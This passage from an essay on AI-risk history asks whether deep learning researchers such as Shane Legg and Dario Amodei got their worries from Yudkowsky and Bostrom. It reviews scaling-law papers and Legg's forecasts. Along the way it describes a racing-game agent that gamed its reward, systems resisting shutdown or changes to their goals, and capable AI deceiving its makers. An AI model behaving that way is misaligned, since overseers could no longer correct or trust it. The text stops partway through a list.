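# Did deep learning researchers who watched scaling trends learn to worry about AI from earlier AI-risk writers?

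## The researchers, the risk writers and the question of who influenced whom

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a neural network, a program built from many layers of simple numerical units, learns a task from examples. Most of the progress in AI since about 2012 has come from deep learning, and much of that from training larger networks on more data with more computing power. Some researchers who noticed this early also came to fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, including human extinction. They include Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI; Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI and now runs its rival Anthropic; Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI; and several members of the team that built OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

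An older and smaller circle of writers, few of whom had ever trained a neural network, had been warning of the same danger since the early 2000s. How much weight the researchers' agreement deserves depends on whether they learned their worry from these writers. If they had never met the argument and grew alarmed by watching networks improve, their alarm is a second piece of evidence. If they had read the argument first, they may partly be repeating it, and their agreement is weaker evidence. They could still be right, and they could have tested the argument honestly against what they saw at work.

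### The risk writers

The fear is older than the organisations that came to promote it. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". He added the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote of the possible "physical extinction of the human race". Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, classes all this as speculation and dates more formal work from the 2000s, chiefly by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom.

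Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Institute, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, says in its own history that the founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the Institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The change was probably gradual, since Yudkowsky had already published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long document, in 2001.

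From about 2006 to 2012 the Institute put most of its effort into building an audience. Its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, drew about 1,000 people by 2011. Yudkowsky also wrote at length for Overcoming Bias, a group blog on rationality that began in November 2006, with the economist Robin Hanson as the other main contributor. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, his posts there became the seed material for a new community site, LessWrong, in February 2009. Most of LessWrong concerned how to reason well, with AI as one subject among several, so a regular reader might have absorbed a good deal of the AI-risk case or very little of it. The Institute hoped readers would absorb a good deal. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) put the site's audience at over 100,000 unique visitors a month and listed recruiting supporters there among its strategies. The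 Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, in December 2012, and the following month it announced its new name, MIRI, to end the confusion between the two organisations (MIRI, 2013).

Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and found that the chapter on AI kept growing. That chapter became *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a bestseller that the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) page lists as published on 3 July 2014.

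The book brings together arguments that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few others had developed over the previous decade. They argued that an AI able to improve its own design might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, perhaps quickly. Intelligence, meaning skill at prediction and planning, is compatible with almost any final goal (Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis"), so a more intelligent system isn't necessarily kinder. Almost any goal also gives a system reasons to keep running, gather resources and resist having its goal changed, which Bostrom calls "instrumental convergence". His usual example is a system that has the sole goal of making paperclips and turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory.

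None of these steps involves neural networks or depends on a measured rate of progress. Someone could have accepted all of them in 2005 and still thought the danger was a century away.

Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good, brought money and a wider public to the subject. The movement took its name in late 2011, and part of it gives priority to AI risk. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had started the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. In the GiveWell blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky traced everything he then knew about the subject to LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and conversations with Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, became a main funder of AI safety after Karnofsky, a sceptic for years, changed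 his mind. According to Sandberg, it also became the largest supporter of Bostrom's institute, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

These organisations were always connected. Bostrom's institute helped start the blog that LessWrong grew out of, and had Yudkowsky speak at its 2008 conference on global catastrophes. A researcher who knew people at one of the organisations could probably have been introduced to people at the others.

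### The researchers who bet on larger networks

Neural networks are decades old, and for much of that time most AI researchers thought they had little promise. In autumn 2012 AlexNet, a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its basic ideas were old, but it had better hardware and more training images than earlier networks. Laboratories responded by spending far more on computation. Until then, the computing power used to train the leading systems had doubled about every two years. For the following years, Burden cites estimates of the doubling time that range from 3.4 months to about ten months.

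This question concerns a minority of deep learning researchers, who suspected that existing methods would keep improving if they were simply enlarged. Many others who admired AlexNet still expected further progress to depend on new ideas. A regular improvement observed as methods are enlarged is called a scaling trend, and a formula fitted to one is a scaling law. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, made the minority's suspicion hard to ignore. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in a text, yet with a suitable prompt it could add numbers, summarise an article or answer questions.

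| Date | Public milestone |
|---|---|
| July 2000 | Founding of the Singularity Institute |
| 2005 | Founding of the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2007 | Founding of GiveWell |
| February 2009 | Launch of LessWrong |
| 2010 | Founding of DeepMind |
| September 2011 | Announcement of GiveWell Labs, forerunner of Open Philanthropy |
| Autumn 2012 | AlexNet's contest victory |
| July 2014 | Publication of *Superintelligence* |
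| December 2015 | Founding of OpenAI |
| May 2020 | Release of the GPT-3 paper |

The Singularity Institute was founded in 2000, twelve years before AlexNet. The case for AI risk was therefore already free to read online when researchers watched large networks improve after 2012, so the public chronology is weak evidence of who influenced whom. We need to know the order in which each researcher read the risk arguments, noticed the scaling trends and began to worry. The best evidence for this is transcripts, emails and posts from the time, rather than recollections from after AI risk became a famous subject.

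### Contact, exposure, priming and the independent route

It is easy to confuse the claim that a researcher knew earlier AI-risk writers with the claim that she got her worry about AI from them. Four terms help to distinguish these claims.

Contact here means documented acquaintance with people or organisations that promoted AI-risk ideas. Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, spoke at a conference that Bostrom's institute held in January 2011. According to Sandberg, the organisers circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* among attendees. Hassabis's attendance counts as contact, but it doesn't show that he read the manuscript.

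Exposure here means documented reading or discussion of the arguments themselves. In May 2011 Amodei joined a telephone call between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Singularity Institute. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records Amodei discussing the Institute's concept of "friendly AI" and doubting that it would apply at all to what actually happens. He clearly knew the argument but did not accept it as it stood.

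Priming is exposure that changed how someone interpreted later evidence about AI progress. Karnofsky, a funder rather than an AI researcher, gives an unusually clear example in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had long argued with the Institute's supporters over whether powerful AI would be an "agent" that pursues aims or a "tool" that only reports. He then took the success of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) as a sign that agents might be easier to build than tools. Someone who had never had that argument would not have drawn this lesson from the same results. Few people document their own reasoning this well, so priming is much harder to prove than exposure.

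A researcher takes an independent route by coming to worry about AI through technical evidence or general reasoning, without learning from the earlier risk writers. I. J. Good is the safe example, because he was writing in 1965, before the Singularity Institute existed. Independence is harder to establish for anyone working in the 2010s, because the lack of a record that they read the risk writers is only weak evidence that they didn't. It is also unclear whether to count a researcher who got the idea from Good or a science-fiction novel, and so learned it from someone other than Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

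### Four explanations and what each predicts

Perhaps the researchers learned to worry from the earlier writers. Tallinn did. He said on the 2011 call that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, and he already put the chance of humanity dying in a disaster caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do) in double digits. AlexNet was more than a year away, so its success cannot have caused his worry. If the deep learning researchers resembled him, we should find in their records that they read the risk writers, then became worried, and only then saw the trends, which would have done little more than bring the expected date forward. Colleagues who saw the same trends without having read the writers should have stayed mostly calm. There were probably many such colleagues, since Karnofsky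 gathered from friends in machine learning that many points in *Superintelligence* were new to the people they worked with. But this evidence is second-hand, and it describes the field at large, most of which was not following scaling trends closely.

The worry may instead have come from the trends themselves. In that case, researchers should have become worried fairly soon after seeing the trends, whatever they had read before, and those who had never read LessWrong should worry about as often as those who had. The record could still show contact with the risk writers, but as a result of the worry, since people who become alarmed look for others who already are. However, the risk writers were also following trends. In a 1997 paper, Bostrom estimated that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024, the kind of forecast that relies on the steady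 growth of computer hardware. So a researcher who extrapolated a trend and became worried may have been doing what the writers had already done. The trends also show only that systems are becoming more capable, and the belief that capable systems are dangerous has to come from somewhere else.

If researchers needed both the risk writers' arguments and the scaling trends to become worried, then someone typically hears the argument, rejects or ignores it, and years later sees results that make it look urgent. People with only one of the two should be largely unworried, whether they are early LessWrong readers who thought AGI was remote or engineers who watched the scaling curves and thought about products. A documented objection from before the trends, like Amodei's in 2011, is therefore evidence against the view that reading the arguments was enough. It doesn't show whether the trends were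 enough on their own or both were needed, because either explanation allows for an unconvinced reader who later changes his mind.

The remaining possibility is a common cause. Shared friends, or a taste for very large ideas, might have led the same people both to the risk writers and to an ambitious bet on neural networks, with neither interest producing the other. The Singularity Institute's 2011 plan proposed looking for researchers at the Math Olympiad and at programming contests and, if money allowed, running a summer programme for students with results such as a top-50 place in the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition. A deep learning laboratory would want much the same young people. If this explanation is right, the two interests could have developed in either order, and exposure to the risk writers should make no difference among people from the same circle and of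 similar temperament. I expect temperament left little trace in the archives, so this explanation is the hardest of the four to test.

Legg, Sutskever, Amodei, Christiano and the GPT-3 group may not all fit the same explanation. Their histories also can't settle the question alone, because they are of interest for having both seen the trends and come to worry. They need to be compared with people who saw the trends but had not met the argument for AI risk, and such people quickly became scarce. Bill Gates and Elon Musk both recommended *Superintelligence*, and an early review by Brundage, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, relayed Bostrom's remark that his ideas had gained traction at major technology companies. After the book came out in the summer of 2014, hardly anyone at a leading laboratory can have missed the argument altogether. That leaves less than two years, between AlexNet's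 victory and the book's publication, when a researcher could quite plausibly have watched large networks improve without ever hearing why anyone thought them dangerous.

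## What a scaling trend shows and what it leaves out of the case for AI risk

The best-known measurements of scaling all appeared after *Superintelligence*, the earliest in December 2015, seventeen months later. A researcher who became worried between 2012 and 2014 therefore had only informal impressions of scaling to go on. The measurements are still the firmest evidence that networks improve steadily as they grow, but they measure only how fast a network's errors shrink. Someone who fears catastrophe must also have beliefs about what such a network could do, what it would do and how much damage would follow.

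### Three measurements, 2015 to 2020

*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes speech recognition research at the Silicon Valley AI laboratory of Baidu, the Chinese search company. The team trained a network with 68 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) on random samples of the laboratory's English recordings. Its word error rate fell from 29.2 percent with 120 hours of speech to 13.8 percent with 1,200 hours and 8.5 percent with 12,000 hours. The paper describes this as a power law, a curve on which every tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by the same factor, and puts the reduction at about 40 percent each time. The results fit that only loosely, since the first tenfold increase cut the error by 53 percent and the second by 39 percent. Enlarging one network design from 18 million to 100 million parameters also lowered the error,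 from 10.6 to 7.8 percent. Amodei later told Big Technology, a technology publication, that these smooth trends had a big impact on him.

Two years later, a Baidu team with some of the same members looked beyond speech. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used roughly 50 years of graphics-processor time to train networks for speech recognition, translation, image classification and language modelling, which means predicting the next word or character. For each task, they trained on increasingly large portions of the data and found the best network for each portion. Error followed a power law in all four areas, though with very different slopes. Ten times the data halved the error in speech recognition but cut the error of word-predicting networks by only about 14 percent. A better network design usually lowered the whole curve without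 making it steeper, which is a good reason to favour scale over better design. They also found that a network of fixed size stops improving once the dataset becomes too large for it, which may explain the smaller second step in the 2015 speech results.

The pattern was not entirely new. Hestness and colleagues noticed what looked like a power law in a 2001 study by Michele Banko and Eric Brill, who had trained programs to choose between easily confused words. Some evidence for scaling therefore dates from about a year after the Singularity Institute was founded.

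The measurement that gave scaling laws their name came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, in sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Their measure of error was the loss. At each point in a text the network gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. When data were plentiful, the loss followed

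L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, α is about 0.076 and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13. The constant depends on how one splits text into tokens and has no deeper meaning, while α sets the slope.

Multiplying the number of parameters, N, by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84. For a network with one billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.38, which means the network gives the right token a probability of about 9 percent, as a geometric average. With ten billion parameters, the loss is 1.99 and the probability is 14 percent. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

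| Work | Task | What grew tenfold | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Speech recognition | Data | 0.47, then 0.61 |
| Hestness and colleagues | Speech recognition | Data | 0.50 |
| Hestness and colleagues | Image classification | Data | 0.49 |
| Hestness and colleagues | Translation | Data | 0.74 |
| Hestness and colleagues | Predicting words | Data | 0.86 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Predicting tokens | Data | 0.80 |
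| Kaplan and colleagues | Predicting tokens | Parameters | 0.84 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Predicting tokens | Computing power | 0.89 |

The improvement was strikingly regular, though 16 percent may look small for a network ten times as large. The trend held across six orders of magnitude in size, and varying the network's ratio of width to depth fortyfold had only a slight effect on the loss.

### How later work revised the 2020 formula

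Taken literally, the 2020 formula lets the loss fall to zero, which is impossible because nobody can always predict a writer's next word. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trends must eventually level off, and calculated that their laws would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models and fitted

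L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens, A and B are constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found that the fitting program had stopped too early, and re-estimated the constants. With either set, and unlimited data, going from one billion to ten billion parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.91 instead of 0.84. The next tenfold increase gives about 0.96, since most of the remaining loss is the floor. Yet on the re-estimated constants the part above the floor shrinks by more than half each time, so the same curve can look like fading returns or like steady progress.

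The 2022 work also changed the advice on how to use computing power. Given ten times as much of it, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the network 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both about 3.2-fold. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, on more than four times the data with the same amount of computing power. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) found that most of the disagreement arose because the 2020 study used small models and didn't count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model.

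Researchers have not settled the exact form of the scaling law. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the 2020 and 2022 formulas and predicts most held-out results more accurately than the 2022 formula does. These revisions concern the slope, the floor and the best mix of size and data. They do not overturn the finding that most impressed the early believers, that larger networks with more data keep improving in a regular way.

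### From a falling curve to a fear

A researcher who moves from such a curve to a fear of catastrophe has to accept something like this chain:

- The trend continues.
- Lower loss brings general ability.
- That ability reaches human level soon.
- A system that able may act against its makers' intentions, or people may misuse it.
- The harm would be very large.

The curves directly support the belief that the trend will continue, and later evidence strengthened the case. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power (the wording is "at most 10,000x less") and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss soon after training began. The case was weaker between 2015 and 2020, when people who believed the trend would continue were mostly relying on the fact that it had held so far. In 2020, Kaplan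 and colleagues had no solid theory of why the laws held, and admitted that this made it hard to know when to trust them. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues have since derived the slope for limited data from the statistics of text in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), and their predictions closely match experiments on two datasets.

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss brings general ability. They suggested that smooth improvement in loss might hide seemingly qualitative changes in what a model can do. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, while specific abilities, such as arithmetic or programming, are very hard to predict. He compared this to the difference between forecasting average weather and forecasting the weather on a particular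 day. Even Amodei evidently didn't come to believe in general AI directly from a curve for one task. He said that at first he took the pattern to be true only of speech recognition or a narrow class of models, and generalised it between 2014 and 2017 as he saw it elsewhere.

The bet broadly paid off with GPT-3, but loss is still only loosely linked to ability. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, report that as models grow, some tasks improve steadily, others plateau and a few get worse. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI, and proposes perplexity, a restatement of the loss, as a shared measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but points out that it does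 not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. That stage matters a good deal. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among models with published parameters, ability at a constant perplexity rises about half as fast as ability at the frontier, an improvement that the loss alone would not show.

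Scaling curves plot loss against parameters, data or computation, so predicting that AI will reach human level *soon* also requires estimating which loss corresponds to human intelligence and when AI will reach it. Human performance can be measured on a narrow task. Amodei and colleagues paid people to transcribe the same recordings as their speech recognition system, which beat them on three of four sets of read speech but made almost twice as many errors on speech recorded in real noise. There is no such simple comparison for intelligence in general. Estimating a date requires a forecast of how fast spending and hardware will grow, as Bostrom's 1997 estimate did. Progress can also change pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of abilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before. The acceleration came in April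 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived, and nobody could have predicted it from the 2020 curves.

Scaling curves give almost no support to the belief that a capable system may act against its makers' intentions. A falling loss shows that a network is getting better at predicting text, but not what a system built from that network would try to do or whether its makers could correct it. Amodei made much the same point to Patel when he said that alignment and values "are not guaranteed to emerge with scale", because a model learns to predict what comes next and nothing in that task determines what it should value. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a similar claim about intelligence in general. Because the two claims agree, it is hard to tell whether someone who holds this view got it from training networks or from reading Bostrom.

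Worrying about misuse requires less theory. Accurate speech recognition makes it easy to search millions of recorded telephone calls, and a researcher can see what a police state could do with that without having read any AI-risk writer. This worry grows as systems become more capable, so scaling trends support it, at least for someone who already thinks about misuse.

For the harm to be very large, the system must also be so powerful or widespread that people cannot contain it. I. J. Good argued that an intelligence explosion would produce such a system. If anything, the scaling curves are weak evidence against an explosion, since each equal reduction in loss takes far more compute than the last, but a small reduction might still bring a large gain in ability. Someone could also conclude that people could not contain AI without assuming an explosion, by imagining very many copies of a human-level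 system at work throughout the economy.

### Where the missing beliefs could have come from

Yudkowsky and Bostrom offered all the missing beliefs together, but others also contributed to the case. Burden traces instrumental convergence back to Stephen Omohundro, and describes how Soares and colleagues showed that a shutdown button doesn't easily solve the problem, because a system that values being shut down too little will resist, and one that values it too much will try to make people press the button.

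Older and more respectable authorities had also raised concerns about AI. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would probably take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that people who cannot easily interfere with a machine had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Any student of computing could have met the worry in these works, or in Good's 1965 paper, without reading LessWrong.

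The behaviour of trained agents was another possible source. In December 2016 Jack Clark and Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described an agent that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, so the agent went round in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race. This is direct evidence that a system can do what its training rewards instead of what its designers wanted. But most programmers would have found it funny, fixed the scoring and moved on. A person probably had to have the larger argument about AI risk in mind already to see a small version of a catastrophe in it, which would make it a case of priming.

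Researchers could have arrived at a milder worry through ordinary prudence. People are careful with nuclear power and new drugs without a special theory of either. Someone who expects a technology as powerful as human intelligence, built by methods that nobody fully understands, has reasons for caution that don't depend on Bostrom's arguments. Those reasons support testing and safeguards, but concluding that there is a serious chance of extinction requires a further argument.

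### "You can't help but be concerned"

Clark, who left OpenAI with Amodei to start Anthropic, gave the best short case that researchers could come to worry about AI independently of earlier AI-risk writers. He told Big Technology in 2025 that Amodei looked at the technology and assumed it would work. If you assume that, "in the sense that it's going to be as smart as a person", Clark said, then "you can't help but be concerned of the safety things in some sense".

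This argument is better than it looks. That the trend continues and leads to general, human-level ability is already assumed in the condition about being as smart as a person. The remaining step is from ability to danger, and everyone knows enough about people to take it. People have their own purposes, and capable people sometimes deceive those they work for. A company that could hire a million brilliant strangers overnight would want to know something about their characters before giving them access to everything. None of this reasoning requires the paperclip factory, and a deep learning researcher could easily have thought of it independently.

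But many people expected AI to succeed and were not worried. As Burden recounts, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil confidently predicted that a "singularity" of runaway technological progress would arrive in 2045, and he was optimistic that humanity could control human-level AI. The founders of the Singularity Institute are an even stronger example, because at first the prospect of machines smarter than people only made them want to build them sooner. Yudkowsky, who later became the most insistent in warning about AI, fully shared Clark's assumption and still needed a separate argument before he changed course.

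Clark could answer that most people who expect AI to succeed are imagining something less than a person. That is plausible for many engineers. Hestness and colleagues, for example, proposed using their curves to debug models, set accuracy targets, decide how much data to collect and plan computer systems. But the answer doesn't apply to Kurzweil or the Institute's founders, who imagined something far more than a person. They disagreed with Amodei about whether a very intelligent machine would be good, or at least controllable, and no scaling curve could have settled that. So "can't help" is too strong. Someone who expects AI to succeed has reason to think about the danger and may well become worried, but that depends on what she believes about the aims of intelligent machines.

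The remark is even weaker evidence about how Amodei came to worry. Big Technology places it after GPT-3, when his existing interest in safety grew. He had discussed "friendly AI" by phone with Karnofsky and Tallinn in 2011, and had co-written a paper on AI's potential for bad behaviour at Google, before he joined OpenAI in 2016. Clark may be right about why the concern grew as the models improved. To explain how it began, we would need to know when Amodei first thought that a very capable machine might have different goals from its makers, and whether he had read that idea in someone else's work.

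## Shane Legg and Paul Christiano: contact with the Singularity Institute before large neural networks

Legg and Christiano both knew Yudkowsky's ideas before AlexNet, and both had written about the dangers of advanced AI by the end of 2010. Their worry cannot have come from large neural networks, because hardly anyone had trained one yet. But Legg had been following a different trend, the growth of computing power, perhaps since before the Singularity Institute existed. Christiano encountered the argument that advanced AI is dangerous as a student, and turned to neural networks only afterwards.

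### Legg's forecast came from computer hardware

Legg, who had degrees in mathematics and computer science, was a postdoctoral researcher in 2009 at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for computational neuroscience at University College London. At the end of that year he reviewed his predictions in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years and extended the curve to about 10^18 calculations per second by 2020. (The first officially ranked machine of that speed appeared in 2022.) He concluded that hardware was unlikely to delay AGI, and that the main question was whether anyone would find the right algorithms. His most likely date for roughly human-level AGI was 2025 and his average was 2028, with a 90 percent chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036. Al Fin (2009) shared the forecast the same month in *Another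 Prediction for Human-Level AI*.

Legg also wrote that he had been predicting 2025 for the past ten years, so the forecast dates from about the time Yudkowsky was founding the Institute. He recalled people telling him in 1990 that supercomputers could not keep growing exponentially for another decade. If he remembered correctly, he was arguing about the trend ten years before the Singularity Institute existed, so he could not have first learned about it there. He was writing from memory, but he did so before the success of deep learning could give him a reason to embellish.

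Reading Kurzweil probably led Legg from this interest to a predicted date. Legg has since said that he formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which projects the growth of computing power into the coming decades. The 2009 post implies a date a year or two earlier, a small discrepancy for such old memories. Legg's doctoral thesis, which his university accepted in June 2008, is better evidence of Kurzweil's influence. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) cites Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec for an estimate of the brain's computing power. A human cortex has around 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and the cells fire up to about 100 times a second, which gives 10^16 operations per second. The fastest computer of 2008 could perform 10^15, and engineers were already designing machines ten times as fast. If the brain's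 computing power were a hundred times the estimate, Legg reckoned, a sufficient computer would be ten years away.

He had long doubted Kurzweil's claim that the growth of computing power is itself speeding up, and he partly accepted it only after compiling the data for his own graph.

None of this was a scaling trend in the sense of a model improving as it grows, since computers get faster whether or not any AI program benefits. Legg relied on neuroscience for the algorithms. Researchers had found that the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning, which he took as a hint that a working AGI could use it too. He guessed that within ten years deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, and several related methods could do the job of the cortex. He had also read that graphics cards made large deep belief networks about 100 times faster to train. AlexNet would depend on such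 cards three years later. But in the thesis, neural networks were just one of a dozen techniques that might suddenly advance.

One exchange under the 2009 post is better evidence about influence than the forecast itself. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, asked how Legg could be 90 percent sure of such a narrow range of dates when people of similar knowledge disagreed. He mentioned that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, disagreed very strongly. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right." Shulman was urging less confidence in an early date, so Legg was hardly repeating the Institute's line on timing. Legg's reply also suggests that he already thought an early arrival would be bad.

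Legg's median forecast has barely changed since. *Shane Legg's Vision* (Losey, 2023) reports that he gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, and he gave the same odds in a later interview described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

| Date of statement | Legg's forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2009 | Human-level AGI most likely in 2025, average 2028, 90 percent between 2018 and 2036 |
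| 2011, to LessWrong | 10 percent by 2018, 50 percent by 2028, 90 percent by 2050 |
| December 2011 | Most likely in 2025, average 2028 |
| 2023 | 50 percent by 2028 |
| Later interview | 50 percent for "minimal AGI" by 2028 |

Legg may now be forecasting something slightly different. "Minimal AGI" means an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do, and he expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional human achievements, three to six years later. But his forecast has stayed the same through AlexNet, GPT-3 and everything since, so it cannot have come from them.

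### How Legg met the argument for danger

Before his doctorate, Legg worked at WebMind, a start-up founded by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, according to the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg*. By 2003 Legg was taking part in an email list about AGI, where Goertzel and Yudkowsky both argued at length.

One of Legg's exchanges with Yudkowsky was about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly rational agent. (Hutter later supervised Legg's thesis.) Yudkowsky had said that people could meet a certain fair challenge that a computable version of AIXI could not. Legg guessed that it might involve statements like Gödel's, which are true but unprovable within a given system. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI would learn to judge such statements at least as well as people do. This exchange shows that the two were in contact, but it was about logic, so it doesn't show that Legg had encountered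 the case for AI risk. But Yudkowsky also argued about the danger of AI on the list. He described to Goertzel an AI that asks its programmer for permission to experiment with proteins so that it can design a better antibiotic, and a year later has turned the whole solar system into computing machinery. A regular reader of the list could hardly have missed the idea, though it is unclear when Legg began to take it seriously.

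His research may have led him part of the way on its own. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. Legg and Hutter turned it into a definition of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. The sum runs over all computable environments. By this definition, an agent is intelligent if it collects a lot of reward in many environments, especially simple ones.

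The formula places no restriction on what the reward is for, so a machine could score extremely well while pursuing any goal. This is close to what Bostrom later called the orthogonality thesis. Scaling curves give no reason to believe it, but it was built into a theory Legg had worked on for four years. He concluded at the end of his thesis that "power amplifies intention" and that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. He could have reached that conclusion from Hutter's mathematics without Yudkowsky's help.

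Legg had also read the risk writers. In the same chapter he called the Singularity Institute perhaps the "premier organisation" working on safe AI, and named Yudkowsky as its main researcher and Bostrom among those who had spoken or written about the danger. He quoted Good on the intelligence explosion but ended the quotation just before Good's proviso that the machine be docile. His own case for concern was modest. He argued that intelligent machines might be possible in the foreseeable future and would have a profound impact, so it was prudent to prepare early, because ethics tends to lag behind technology. He also noted that none of Yudkowsky's work had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals.

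Ideas also moved from researchers to the Institute. It listed a paper by Hutter among its core readings, and Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the Institute, was examining whether AIXI could help in studying the safety of intelligent machines. Burden describes the 2000s as the period when writers on AI risk began to treat AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. AIXI is the purest example of such an agent, so by 2008 Legg was contributing to the theory behind concerns about AI risk.

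Legg won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence after he finished his doctorate, according to his speaker biography in *Machine super intelligence* (2009), the announcement of a London talk. The prize is firm evidence of contact, but it cannot explain why he wrote about risk in his thesis, because he won it afterwards. It also did not make him a member of the organisation. In the LessWrong discussion under XiXi's *Why training A.I. isn’t like training your pets*, one commenter had to point out that Legg was not "from the Singularity Institute" but a researcher in London.

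In *Interview with Shane Legg*, an undated conversation from roughly this period, Legg told Despres that he would like to make a significant contribution to AI safety but wasn't expecting much, because the problem was so tricky. He thought the risks would start to matter in practice once AI had passed human level in the mid-2020s. When Despres asked about the extropians, technology enthusiasts on whose email list Yudkowsky had been active in the 1990s, Legg said he didn't know much about them. He seems to have reached the subject through AI research rather than through the futurist circle where Yudkowsky started.

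The forecast and the fear came together in the London talk, which Legg gave to about 50 people on 31 October 2009. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, set out the argument of the last slide. By the early 2020s, Legg assumed:

- Desktop computers would run at 10^15 calculations per second.
- Researchers would have powerful algorithms that explained and reproduced deep belief networks.
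- Neuroscientists would understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well.

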